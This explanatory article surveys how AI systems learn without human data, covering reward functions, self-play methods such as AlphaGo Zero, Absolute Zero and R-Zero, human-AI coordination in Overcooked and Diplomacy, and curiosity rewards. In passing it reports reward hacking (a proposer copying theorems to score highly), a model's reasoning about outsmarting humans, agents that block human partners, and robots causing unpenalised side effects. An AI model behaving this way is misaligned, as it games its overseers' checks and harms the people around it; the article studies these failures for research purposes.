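# Learning skills without human data: who sets the training signal, and what counts as bad behaviour

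## What a training signal is, and what people usually supply

Machine learning adjusts a computer program using data, so nobody has to write out its behaviour line by line. Most of the data behind the best-known systems comes from people, who wrote text, demonstrated tasks or rated answers. Other systems learn from data they produce themselves. For example, a chess program plays millions of games against a copy of itself, and a simulated robot tries out movements and records where each one leaves it. This data can teach a program things that no person showed it, but people then lose their usual way of indicating what they want and what they would hate to see happen.

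Learning needs a training signal, whether or not people are involved. This signal is the number or target that determines which of a program's behaviours become more likely and which become less likely.

### Policy, trajectory, reward and return

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A walking robot might observe camera images, joint angles and force readings, and its actions are the torques its motors apply. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and training means changing those numbers. Most policies are partly random, so a robot that sees the same view twice might turn left once and right once. This randomness leads it to behaviour that nobody planned.

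A trajectory is the record of one run: an observation, the action that followed, the next observation, and so on to the end. At each step a reward function, which is a rule that turns behaviour and its results into a score, produces a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that change a policy so that the rewards along its trajectories add up to more. The quantity they try to raise is the expected return:

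$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is a trajectory of $T$ steps that the policy produces, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by probability.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives an example in which only three trajectories are possible from a starting point, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. A policy that follows them 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time has an expected return of 0.5, while one that follows them 20, 70 and 10 per cent of the time has an expected return of 7.5. The trajectories and their returns stay the same, and reinforcement learning consists of shifting the probabilities with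 which the policy follows them.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used training procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The program makes several attempts at the same problem. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards, and makes the above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the rewards don't change the policy. So a penalty for breaking a vase has no effect on the policy until some attempt breaks one.

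A training signal can also be a target, a right answer that the program's output should match. In ordinary supervised learning, a person supplies the target. In self-supervised learning, a procedure computes it from the data. For example, the procedure can hide the next word of a sentence and use that word as the target for the program's prediction. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text this way. Pretraining is the long first stage of this learning, on trillions of words, before anyone rates or rewards the model's output. The name "self-supervised" is slightly misleading here because people wrote the text, even though nobody labels the answers. A robot that learns to predict its next camera image from the last one uses the same method on data it collected itself.

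A skill is a policy that reliably brings about a recognisable kind of outcome, such as walking forward or pushing a box to the wall. A verifier is a program or rule that checks a result automatically. In the standard cases Yang and colleagues give, a rule compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or a computer runs generated code against a set of tests. A person may have written the solution or the tests, but nobody has to check each new attempt.

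### Demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards

People usually shape a policy by showing it what to do, choosing between things it has done, or writing down how to score it.

Learning from demonstrations is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning. A person steers a robot with a joystick while a recorder stores each observation and the action the person took. Training then raises the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action in each recorded situation, without using a reward function. The weakness, Santana explains, is that the recordings cover only situations the demonstrator got into. A small error takes the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where its next action is less reliable, and the errors compound. In one remedy, called DAgger, the person labels the situations that the learner itself reached with the action it should have taken.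 This works well but requires the person to be available throughout training.

Comparisons need less from the person. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learned to score behaviour so that its scores fit these choices. Its formula gives two clips with equal total scores an equal chance of being picked, and gives a clip that leads by one point about a 73 per cent chance. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trained the policy to earn high scores from the predictor, while the contractors compared new clips. About an hour of human time was enough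 to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

Engineers write rewards for walking by hand. The reward in *CARO* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots, has fourteen terms. At each step, the robot earns up to 1.0 for moving at the commanded speed and up to 0.5 for turning at the commanded rate. It loses 1.0 for each contact force above a small threshold, and smaller amounts for slipping feet, jerky actions and heavy use of the motors. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses fewer terms and weights them differently, with 7.0 for matching the commanded speed and 0.75 for staying "alive", which means that the robot's base, hips and thighs touch nothing. These weights reflect human judgements too, such as how much slipping to accept for a given amount of speed.

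The three kinds of data differ in whether they contain negative examples, meaning behaviours or outcomes that someone has marked as bad. Demonstrations normally contain none, since the demonstrator is trying to do the task well. A comparison contains a weak one, because the losing clip was worse than the winner but not necessarily bad. A penalty in a written reward marks a whole class of outcomes as bad, including ones that have not happened yet.

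### The robot in the room

Suppose someone leaves a four-legged robot for a week in a room with some boxes, a vase and an open stairwell, to learn whatever skills it can. The vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, they wrote, it will probably knock the vase over. They called this a negative side effect. A side effect is a change to the world that the task does not require and the reward function does not include.

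A person can supply the training signal through demonstrations, for example by steering the robot across the room ten times and passing the vase at a metre's distance each time. The robot learns to pass at a metre, but the recordings don't show why the path curves. They contain no broken vase, and they would look the same if the person had been avoiding a loose floorboard. They also don't cover what to do if the robot slips and ends up leaning against the vase.

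Ratings address bad behaviour more directly. A person watches two clips, sees the vase broken in one, and picks the other. The reward predictor then learns to give lower scores to similar scenes, which may include ones with a broken glass or lamp. But this requires the vase to have already broken, in reality or in simulation, and a rater to have seen the clip. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the learner's interactions.

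A written rule can cover breaking a vase before any such accident has happened, provided its author thought of the vase. The collision term in *CARO* would penalise contact with a vase, but only as it would contact with a box or a wall. The "alive" term in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* would not register a vase that a foot kicked over. Even when a penalty applies, other rewards can outweigh it. Suppose that walking round the vase lowers the speed reward by 0.1 for fifty steps, a loss of 5 points, while pushing through it means two steps of contact at 1 point each, a loss of 2. The policy with the higher return pushes through. A constraint, by contrast, is a limit that the policy must respect however much reward it could gain by breaking it. The designer can raise the penalty or add a term for the vase, and then do the same for the lamp and the wall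 socket, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption in this way.

Without any of the three, the robot has only its stream of camera images, joint angles and contact forces, a memory of which actions preceded which changes, and whatever rule the designers installed for turning that stream into a training signal. A breaking vase appears in the stream as a brief force on one leg and a lasting change in the image, much as a sliding box does, and nothing in the record marks one change as worse than the other. The harm falls on the vase's owner, who is not in the room, so the robot's sensors don't record it. A fall down the stairs damages the robot itself, so that harm does show up in its sensors and in everything it can no longer do afterwards. This information arrives late, perhaps after the only fall the robot will survive.

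A test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has the same gap by design. A simulated agent has to get past a box to reach a goal, and its reward covers only reaching the goal. The designers penalise bad behaviour in a separate performance score, which the agent doesn't train on. This score takes off 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, where nobody can get it out again.

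### Why researchers want to do without human data

One reason people want to train without human data, despite its usefulness, is that the supply is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If trends continue, it projects, language models will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The estimate covers public text only, and OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects the broader claim, made by Elon Musk among others, that AI has exhausted human data. The forecast hardly matters for robots, because nobody has ever had trillions of recorded steps to train them on.

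Cost is the more general problem. A learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person score all of it, so they trained a predictor to stand in for the person. But Yang and colleagues point out that judging becomes more expensive again as language models produce longer chains of reasoning and act over more steps, and that once tasks approach expert difficulty, judges may need a model's help to find the mistakes.

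The most ambitious motive is the claim that human judgement caps performance. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that a person who scores an action before seeing its consequences cannot reward a strategy whose merit they don't recognise. They propose taking rewards from events in the environment instead. They cite AlphaZero, a program that found new strategies in chess and Go, and AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more. These examples are good evidence for games and formal mathematics, where a verifier can check every result, but weaker evidence for tasks without such a check.

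The cap is also higher than it may sound, because it depends on what people can recognise, which is well beyond what they can do. The contractors who taught the simulated robot its backflip did not have to perform or demonstrate one; they only had to recognise the better attempt. On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues even found that human comparisons trained a better policy than the task's true reward did. Beyond the cap, people can no longer spot bad results or reward brilliant ones, so removing this restriction also removes a safeguard.

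Scientific curiosity is another reason to study learning without human data. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg in 2025 that supplying the knowledge people already have leaves open the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn for itself. Investors put $1.1 billion into his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn explains that the model learns to maximise a reward that the person training it sets.

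That person is easy to overlook once the labels and ratings are gone. Yang and colleagues describe human supervision as receding in stages, as people go from judging each answer, to building a reusable judge, to letting the system choose even its tasks. But they stress that objectives, tools and starting data still come from people. The first question about any self-taught system is therefore who or what sets its training signal. The second is the problem of the vase: what makes a behaviour bad when no one has labelled it bad, and how a learner could find that out.

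## Self-play: a signal from an opponent or an automatic checker

In Go, the rules provide the training signal by determining who has won, so nobody has to rate individual moves. They also define the only outcome to avoid, which is losing. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so every game produces examples of both success and failure, which the rules label automatically. Researchers have since extended the method to tasks without an opponent, such as programming problems, where an automatic check replaces the final score.

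### How AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games

In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and the rules of Go. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier started by imitating the moves of human experts.

Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs, both useless before training. The first, $p$, gives each possible move a probability. The second, $v$, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts whether the player whose turn it is will win.

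To choose a move, the program doesn't rely on the network alone. It runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game, and makes 1,600 passes from the current position. At each position along the way, a pass takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average prediction $v$ from earlier passes that took move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of those passes, $N$ is the total for all moves from that position, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network rates as likely and that the search has rarely tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position and the search updates the averages along the path. At the end, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities, $\hat p$, and picks its move from these. Because the search has looked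 ahead, $\hat p$ is usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities $p$.

The program plays both sides like this until the game is over. The rules then supply the result $z$, which is +1 for every position the winner faced and −1 for every position the loser faced. Training changes the network's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, to reduce this loss:

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \hat p_a\log p_a+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

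The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual result. If the network valued a position at 0.6 for a player who went on to lose, the term is 2.56, compared with 0.16 if the player won. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third, with a small weight $k$, keeps the numbers in $\theta$ from growing too large. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. The program computes everything in this loop except $z$, which comes from the rules. As a safeguard against getting worse, the program switched to a new network for generating games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best.

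After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had also first learned from human games. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on expert games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did but was worse at winning, which is all that matters in Go. AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

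AlphaGo Zero's training penalises only lost games. Losing by half a point brings the same penalty as losing by fifty, and a move that would baffle any human teacher brings none if it leads to a win. This is the right definition of bad behaviour for a board game, because the rules already cover everything that matters in it.

### Absolute Zero: one model sets the tasks and solves them

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the opponent with a second role for the same language model. The model invents coding tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. A code executor, software that runs Python programs, checks both roles. The name refers to the use of zero human-written problems at this stage of training, though the model had already been pretrained on human text. The researchers supplied only one example task, a program that returns its input unchanged.

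Each task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. Suppose a program adds up the squares of a list of numbers, so that the list 1, 2, 3 gives 14. There are three task types, each of which hides a different part:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the list and has to predict 14.
- In abduction, it sees the program and 14 and has to find an input that gives this result. The list 3, 2, 1 also passes, because the executor runs the program on the solver's answer and compares only the outputs.
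- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program. The executor tests the result on further pairs that the solver has not seen, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising the examples.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on how hard the task turns out to be. The current model attempts each new task eight times, and $\bar r$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed:

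$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\[2pt] 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If two of the eight attempts are correct, $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. With one correct attempt the reward would be 0.875, and with seven it would be 0.125. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the task, so it is highest for the hardest tasks that the model can still solve.

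Zhao and colleagues then add penalties. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5 instead of 0, and a badly formatted response earns −1. The exact size of the penalty for a wrong answer matters less than it may seem, because training rescales rewards within each role and task type, much as Group Relative Policy Optimization does within a group of attempts. If every answer were well formatted, scoring wrong answers 0 or −0.5 would lead to the same update. The effect of the penalties is to rank a well-formatted wrong answer above a badly formatted response.

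The table compares the trained models with others that learned from human-curated problems. All started from a variant of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. Scores are average percentages on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, and the last column is the mean of the two averages.

| Training method | Starting variant | Curated problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
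| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder (rule-based reward) | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| CodeR1 | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Base | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |

The best Absolute Zero model beat the best earlier result, from Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points overall. It never trained on a mathematics problem, yet its maths average rose by 15.2 points during training. But part of its lead comes from starting with the Coder variant. When both methods started from the Base variant, Open-Reasoner-Zero finished 1.8 points ahead, and several models trained on human-curated maths problems scored higher in maths than either Absolute Zero model. Training on curated problems also scored higher with a different starting model,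 Llama-3.1-8B, by 20.5 to 19.2. The results show that self-set tasks can roughly match human-curated ones in areas where a computer can check answers, but not that they are better.

Training the model to propose tasks also contributed less than the method's name might suggest. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted the model for new tasks, the overall score of the Base variant fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Leaving out induction and abduction tasks instead lowered it to 43.3. The method's gains did grow with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

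### A list of forbidden modules

Absolute Zero mainly treats failed checks as bad, but it also treats invalid tasks that way. Before the solver sees a proposed program, the executor confirms that it runs without errors and gives the same output twice. A filter also rejects programs that use forbidden Python modules, which are ready-made packages of code. The published list has fifteen entries and is included in the proposer's instructions. Using a forbidden module makes the task invalid, which earns −1, the lowest reward in the system.

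This list is a negative specification, a statement of what to avoid that people write in advance. Some entries, such as `random` and `datetime`, are banned because their results can change between runs, which would make the checker unreliable. Others, such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs, could let a task affect the computer it runs on. The model can learn to avoid `subprocess` from the list without damaging a computer. It could not have learned this from the executor, which only compares outputs and would pass a program that returned the expected 14 but also deleted a folder.

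Like the hand-written penalties for the robot, the list of restricted packages covers only what people thought to include. Zhao and colleagues name `shutil`, a module that can delete whole folders, as an example of a package they restrict, but their published list omits it. They recommend that others run such code on a separate service, which is safer. The filter and the executor also don't check the model's written reasoning, so neither could catch a passage about outsmarting humans from a Llama model that Zhao and colleagues trained.

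### Removing the executor

A code executor is no help with a mathematics question in ordinary words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without one. They also split the two roles between separate copies of a language model, called the Challenger and the Solver, which train in turns. The Challenger writes mathematics questions. The Solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct, whether or not it is. The Challenger's reward is

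$$r=1-2\left|\hat a-\tfrac12\right|$$

where $\hat a$ is the fraction of answers that agree with the most common one. The reward is 1 when five of the ten agree, 0.6 when three agree, and 0 when all ten do. Absolute Zero's formula would pay 0.7 for a task with three successes in ten and 0.9 for one with a single success. R-Zero aims for the middle because the rewards of a learner that succeeds half the time vary most, and earlier theoretical work links this variance to how much the learner can still gain. The middle is also safer without an executor. When few answers agree, Huang and colleagues point out, the question may be ambiguous or the most common answer unreliable. So the Solver trains only on questions where between three and seven answers agree, and the Challenger loses reward for writing near-duplicates.

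R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 42.6 to 49.9 on average over seven mathematics benchmarks, while Absolute Zero's method reached 46.4. On the 8-billion version, R-Zero raised the average from 48.6 to 53.7, and Absolute Zero's method reached 52.7. With an untrained Challenger, the two models reached only 45.0 and 52.1. Ordinary training on a human-labelled set of mathematics problems brought the smaller model to about 50.6, slightly above R-Zero.

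The improvement did not last. In a longer run on the smaller model, the score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. When a single model played both roles, the score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model that sets its own questions becomes overconfident in its answers. R-Zero treats disagreement with the majority as bad, so a correct answer that differs from the majority earns no reward.

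### Changing what the proposer earns

Difficulty is a crude measure of a task's value, since two equally hard tasks can teach very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) keeps Absolute Zero's coding tasks and executor but pays the proposer for tasks that push the solver in a useful direction. That direction comes from a set of reference problems with known solutions. For each new task, the method computes a gradient, $g$, which describes how the solver's error on a correct solution changes as each of its adjustable numbers changes. It computes a second gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, for the reference solutions. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new task lowers the error on the reference problems by approximately $\eta\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$, where the brackets denote the inner product. This number also grows when $g$ is merely large, so the reward uses only the angle between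 the two:

$$r=\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

A task earns a reward close to 1 if training on it would move the solver in the same direction as training on the reference problems, and a negative reward if it would move the solver in the opposite direction. Tasks that the solver always solves or never solves remain ineligible. In the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. So people chose which skills counted as progress, although the solver never trained directly on those problems.

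Over three runs, *CompassPlay*'s coding score averaged 58.4, compared with 56.9 with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The maths averages were 50.4 and 47.7, but *CompassPlay*'s maths results varied between runs by about as much as this gap, so the coding gain is more reliable. In a single run without proposer training, the maths average was 48.0, slightly above the 47.7 with the difficulty reward. This fits Zhao and colleagues' own finding that training the proposer added little.

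In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to suggest a related one. The proof of the original theorem served as the reference, and the easiest way to match its gradient was to repeat the theorem. By the 75th round, 96 per cent of eligible proposals were close copies, many of them the same theorem with the names changed. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly under a reward function in a way that its designers did not want. The proof checker could not prevent it, because a copy of a true theorem is also true. People noticed the copying and added a penalty for it, multiplying the reward by a novelty factor that falls to zero for an exact copy. With this factor, the method matched the number of theorems that the difficulty reward had reached after 150 rounds, using 40 per cent less computing time, though each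 method was run only once.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer write an entire training environment rather than a single question. The environment is a Python program that defines the situation, the effect of each action and how rewards are given. One simple example is a word-guessing game that gives feedback on each guess, awards 1 for the right word and ends after six tries. The model then switches roles and tries to succeed in the environment it wrote.

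In its designer role, the model also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is the score with the hint minus the score without it. If the hint raises the average score from 0.3 to 0.8, the designer earns 0.5. The designer earns nothing for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, or for a trivial one, where the hint isn't needed. With a 30-billion-parameter model, *SPADE* scored on average 5.3 points higher on eight benchmarks than the best method that trained on a fixed set of environments. It also gained 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of using software tools. Liu and colleagues found that the designer needed documents from a large text collection as raw material, and a memory of earlier environments.

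In this system, the model writes the code that scores behaviour in each environment, so bad behaviour is whatever that code scores low. A generated environment about moving boxes would penalise breaking a vase only if the model had written that penalty. Liu and colleagues discard programs that have faulty syntax or don't run, but a program that runs can still reward the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues warn that when solvers, task generators and evaluators change together, they may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or falls. *SPADE*'s gains on outside benchmarks are evidence that this didn't happen for the skills those benchmarks measure.

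### When success depends on human conventions

None of these systems has to coordinate with a person during a task. AlphaGo Zero did face people's strategies without having trained on them, and it could do so safely because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the learner's average result when it plays policy $\pi$ and its opponent plays $\sigma$. Self-play in such a game aims at the policy with the best worst case:

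$$v^{*}=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

A policy that achieves this gets at least $v^{*}$ against every opponent, including one whose style did not appear in training. Training only approximates such a policy, so it can still have weaknesses, but a human opponent's mistakes generally help the learner.

Self-play loses this protection in cooperative games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the learner picks a branch where it expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks a branch where it expects 8 points for both players, but gets 1, the worst result available, when the human makes a mistake. Coordination can fail even when the partner makes no mistakes. Two cars pass each other safely if both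 keep left or both keep right. Self-play could settle on either habit and score perfectly, but it cannot find out which side people use.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a reward of 20 that goes to both. The game had five layouts, some with narrow passages where the cooks easily collide. The researchers recorded about sixteen games per layout played by pairs of people. They trained an imitation model on half of the recordings by behavioural cloning, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent alongside this model. They trained a second imitation model on the other half to stand in for a human partner in tests. They compared the agent with one trained by self-play and another trained with a population of other agents.

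The agents trained without human data did very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the stand-in. In one layout, self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited there while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, they expected everyone to go round the kitchen in one direction, and kept bumping into people coming the other way until the people gave in. The reward function had no term for blocking a partner, so a collision mattered only through the soups it delayed, and self-play agents that all go round the same way rarely collide.

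The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. For example, they learned to stay out of a corner that a self-play agent always walked through when carrying soup.

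Another possible explanation is that the imitation model helped only because it was erratic and led the agent into more varied situations, in which case human data would not be essential. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training with a population also adds variety and did not solve the problem, but they could not rule it out. Later work partly supports it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which uses self-play to produce a set of deliberately different conventions. Each convention has to work well with itself and badly with the others, and a final agent learns to cooperate with all of them. In a study with 25 people on the layout where players circle the kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The result comes from one layout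 and the margin is narrow, but it suggests that enough variety can prepare an agent for human habits without examples of them, at least in a kitchen with only a few sensible ways to move.

Training with partners who use different efficient strategies does not prepare an agent for a person who wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where onion soup is the best choice under the game's reward. A person who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied pool of self-play partners still added onions to the person's soup, which made it worthless. All the partners in its pool had been trying to maximise the same reward, so it had no experience with a partner who had a different aim. The paper proposes including partners with other preferences, even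 ones that lower the score, which requires someone to think about what preferences people might have.

The board game Diplomacy poses the problem on a larger scale. Seven players command European powers and move at the same time, and a player who never cooperates will struggle to win. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data, in a game with more than $10^{20}$ possible actions per turn. In a two-player version, which is zero-sum, DORA became better than the best humans. With seven players, it had learned a workable way to play among its own copies, but its strategy was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human games and followed different conventions. The same general method succeeded in one version and had problems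 in the other, which suggests that the structure of the game was the cause.

A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) put human play back into the training signal. The researchers first trained an imitation policy, $\tau$, on records of human games. Each player $i$ in self-play then maximised

$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\tau_i)$$

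where $u_i$ is the player's expected score and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its policy departs from the imitation policy. With $\lambda$ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is imitation. The method draws $\lambda$ from a range of values, so that the agent learns to respond to players who follow human habits more or less closely. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. A rating system of the kind chess players use ranked them first and third.

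The added term in effect defines bad behaviour without negative examples, by penalising a move more the less likely people would be to make it. This works where a large record of human play exists, but the term penalises a brilliant new move as much as an equally unusual blunder, so only the score $u_i$ can distinguish them.

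## Curiosity and skill discovery: a signal from the learner itself

Designers can compute a reward from a robot's own record of observations and actions, even when it has no opponent to beat and no code executor to check what it does. Intrinsic motivation is reward of this kind, based on the learner's own predictions, progress or control, with no external task. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan, builds its definition on the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises their typology as separating knowledge-based rewards, which depend on how well a learner can model its surroundings, from competence-based rewards, which depend on how well it can bring about results.

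### Reward for failed predictions

The most common knowledge-based reward is prediction error. A network called a forward model predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the learner's reward grows with the gap between the prediction and the actual observation. The forward model trains on the learner's experience, so the reward for familiar events shrinks, and the policy shifts towards events the model can't yet predict.

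Comparing whole camera images works badly. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so a robot that earns reward for errors in individual pixels could watch a tree for ever. They therefore compare features, a short list of numbers that an encoder network $\phi$ extracts from each image. The encoder learns from a separate task, in which a network has to work out from two consecutive images which action the agent took between them. Leaves don't help with that task, so the encoder has no reason to keep information about them. The reward is

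$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the forward model's prediction of the next features, $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is what the encoder extracts from the actual next image, and $\eta$ sets the scale. With $\eta=1$, a prediction that is off by a distance of 0.1 earns 0.005, and one that is off by 2 earns 2.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze from the video game *Doom*, with nine rooms and a single reward for reaching a goal 270 steps away. A standard learner never solved the task, while the same learner with the curiosity reward eventually reached the goal every time. From a room 350 steps away, it succeeded in about two thirds of runs. It still succeeded when random noise replaced 40 per cent of the image, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse with the noise.

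Curiosity can also replace the task reward entirely. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents that used the features from Pathak and colleagues' earlier work scored higher than random play in about 75 per cent of the Atari games. With a larger training set-up, an agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When a curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game.

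These results still depend partly on human guidance. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches the game score so well because designers arrange levels so that good players keep meeting new things. In a few games where curiosity and score did not match, the curious agents did worse than random play.

Whether a curious agent learns to survive also depends on the environment. Burda and colleagues hid the end-of-game signal from their agents because it can reveal the aim of the game. They wrote that death is then "just another transition", which the agent should avoid only if it is boring. The agents learned to stay alive because dying sent them back to the start of the game, where they could predict almost everything. The agent that Pathak and colleagues trained on *Mario* learned to dodge and kill enemies, although its reward function neither rewarded nor penalised killing. It probably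 learned to do both because they gave it access to more of the level.

### The noisy television

A well-known flaw of using prediction error as a reward is that random events never stop being rewarding. Suppose a pixel on a television turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at each step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the model trains. The error for a sliding box shrinks towards zero with practice, so the agent eventually gets more reward from watching the television than from watching the box.

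The features that Pathak and colleagues used solve this problem only if the agent cannot affect the television. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. To infer whether the agent has just changed the channel, the encoder has to keep information about the picture that the forward model cannot predict. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning, though with enough training the agent sometimes learned to reach the goal reliably. Events that are not random can also keep producing prediction errors if they are too complicated for the model or depend on something out of view.

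### Reward for learning

One way to avoid the television is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, expresses it in terms of data compression. The learner stores its whole history $h$ and keeps looking for regularities that let it describe the history in fewer bits. The reward is the number of bits it saves:

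$$r_t=L_{\text{before}}(h)-L_{\text{after}}(h)$$

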